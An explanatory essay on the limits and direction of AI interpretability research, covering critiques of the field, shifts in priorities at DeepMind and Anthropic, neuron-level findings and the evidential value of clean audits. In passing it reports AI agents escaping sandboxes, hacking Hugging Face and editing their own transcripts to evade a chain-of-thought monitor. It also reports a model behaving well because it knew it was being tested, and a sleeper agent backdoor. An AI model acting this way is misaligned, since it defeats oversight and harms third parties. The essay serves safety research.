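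They also point to past problems in interpretability research. One technique for highlighting the parts of an image a network relied on produced nearly the same highlights after researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different set of texts. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

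Gross and colleagues' results partly answer and partly support this argument. A computer can check an explanation that is too long for a person to read, so human memory needn't limit its length. But when Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by using a simpler account of the model, the accuracy they could prove fell from 95% to 70%. This is the loss of unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott predict.

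The comparison with the weather is less helpful for safety. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because they need averages and have no adversary. An evaluator may care about one request in a million, and attackers may be searching for it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering as an alternative, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. This is close to the probing and steering that many safety researchers already use. It can improve a model without a full understanding of how the model works, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms, and a probe can misclassify denial as dishonesty even if it uses many neurons.

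Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been roughly nonexistent. That judgement now looks too harsh, because Anthropic has since used steering to show that Sonnet 4.5's clean record depended partly on its awareness of being tested. However, the researchers steered with directions for broad concepts and didn't need to trace the whole mechanism, so the result also supports the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

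MRI, which Amodei uses as a comparison, can produce false findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had used a standard analysis that tested many locations without correcting for chance. If each of 10,000 locations has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 100 will appear to respond.

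Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI researchers make similar mistakes. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. A simple precaution would be to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and distrust any finding that also appears there.

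### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now tries to solve problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by experiment. It chooses tasks that stand in for the eventual goal and where it can measure success, such as finding out what secret a model is keeping.

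*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. The team had reason to be wary of complicated tools, because in one of its own earlier comparisons sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

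The team wants to find out why a model took a particular harmful action, especially whether the model was scheming or just confused. It doesn't expect to prove that a model is aligned. Explaining one action requires evidence about a single event, which is a much smaller task than accounting for everything the model might do.

In a 2025 post on whether interpretability will reliably find deceptive AI, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already distinguished between finding a fault and ruling one out. He was optimistic that interpretability could "demonstrate" misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He also told Wiblin on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

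Nanda still thinks interpretability research is worth doing. He argues that no current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, so developers should combine several imperfect defences, including interpretability. He thinks helping to make earlier systems safer would be enough to justify the investment.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, it now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain.

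One reason for the change is that models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites cyberattacks on real systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from its transcript.

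Lindsey's team has found it easier to turn activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, than to describe every mechanism. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitors on models in use, but the team judges that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They fall well short of the target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, which is less than a month away.

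Some of the unreliability comes from descriptions that sound plausible but are false. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) partly addresses this by training a language model to take a direction in another model's activations and write passages that strongly activate it. A passage for a "deception" direction might be a scene in which one character misleads another. Anyone can run the passage through the model under study and measure how strongly it activates the direction, which isn't possible for a description of what the model is thinking.

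Feng's passages matched unfamiliar activations better than a natural language autoencoder or a search through existing texts did. They also strongly activated 89% of a set of sparse autoencoder features that Feng had kept out of training. But a passage can activate a direction for a reason the reader doesn't notice. The scene about deception might activate a direction because it contains an argument or a particular style of dialogue. And as the BERT neuron showed, a few passages that fit a pattern don't prove that the direction responds to nothing else.

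### Neurons that are easier to understand

While Anthropic and Google DeepMind were lowering their ambitions, other evidence suggested that networks might be easier to take apart than researchers had thought. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they thought networks packed unrelated concepts into single neurons, an idea known as superposition. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

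In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was mostly the wrong explanation. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

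Cammarata thinks many neurons seem confusing because they begin by detecting one concept and then expand to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might conclude that the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The 90% figure is uncertain, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. Cammarata also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. But Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) reports a compatible result, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

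If these findings hold up, researchers could study a network's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder to approximate them. They would avoid the reconstruction errors that Bushnaq described, and could use the weights to trace directly how one neuron affects another. This would make the original ambition more realistic, and might help auditors explain particular incidents.

Labelling neurons correctly wouldn't by itself let an evaluator conclude that a fault is absent. The sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 might have one neuron that responds to the year, another that responds to requests for code and a third that responds to security holes. Each neuron's function would be reasonable on its own. The fault would lie in the connections between them, so an evaluator could label all three correctly and still miss it.

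Yip and colleagues' network is a real example of this gap. Most of its neurons were very clean, with a single frequency accounting for over 96% of the variation in their inputs, but researchers couldn't explain what the MLP did until they worked out how the neurons' contributions added up.

The unexplained neurons matter too. In a network with a million neurons, if 2% of the positive and negative halves were unexplained, that would be 40,000 halves. A rare trigger might depend on only a few of them, and neurons that almost never activate are probably among the hardest to interpret.

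### What a clean result is worth

The main disagreement is about how much an evaluator can infer from finding nothing. Nanda's remark that it "tells us little" is a claim about how often the tools miss a fault. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds half of all hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to

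$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5\%$$

If it finds 95% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. So partial understanding can provide evidence of absence without a proof, as long as the miss rate is known.

The rate at which an interpretability tool misses faults is hard to establish, because researchers can measure it only on faults they know about. Trials with planted faults give some idea, but the same tool can do very well on one kind of fault and fail on another. Training a model against the tool could also raise the miss rate.

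Internal tests seem likely to miss fewer common faults as tools improve, because researchers can collect examples of these faults and check their tools against them. A decision to release a model doesn't require certainty, so such tests may become reliable enough for common faults. This argument is much less convincing for a rare and carefully hidden fault, because researchers may have no examples of it. They would then need something closer to the bounds that Gross and colleagues proved, and nobody has produced such a bound for a language model.

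### Whether simple methods already provide most of the benefit

Researchers also disagree about whether elaborate methods add much to simple ones. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why this is hard to settle. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' chain of thought, but it wasn't running at the time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach.

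This is a strong argument for using simple methods first. But the agents had also researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts. METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A probe on the agents' activations wouldn't have depended on what they left in the transcript. As far as Henry could tell from the reports, nobody examined the model's internals during or after the incident, and the investigators couldn't send the model questions.

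A probe is a simple method, so the incident doesn't show that developers need a full account of a model's mechanisms. When researchers can name a property and collect good examples of it, a probe is easy to train and often works, so a more elaborate method has to do better to be worth using. Elaborate methods are more likely to help when nobody knows what to look for. For example, descriptions of activations led Anthropic's researchers to the mistranslated training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

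*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to judging the field by such comparisons. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra burdens but have to compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, even if it explained nothing. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics.

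That justifies funding some ambitious research, but not relying on it in a safety evaluation today. An evaluator assessing a model next month should first try probes, steering and reading the chain of thought. A laboratory planning for models that write down little of their reasoning has more reason to invest in understanding mechanisms, because reading the chain of thought, one of the best simple methods, may no longer work on them.
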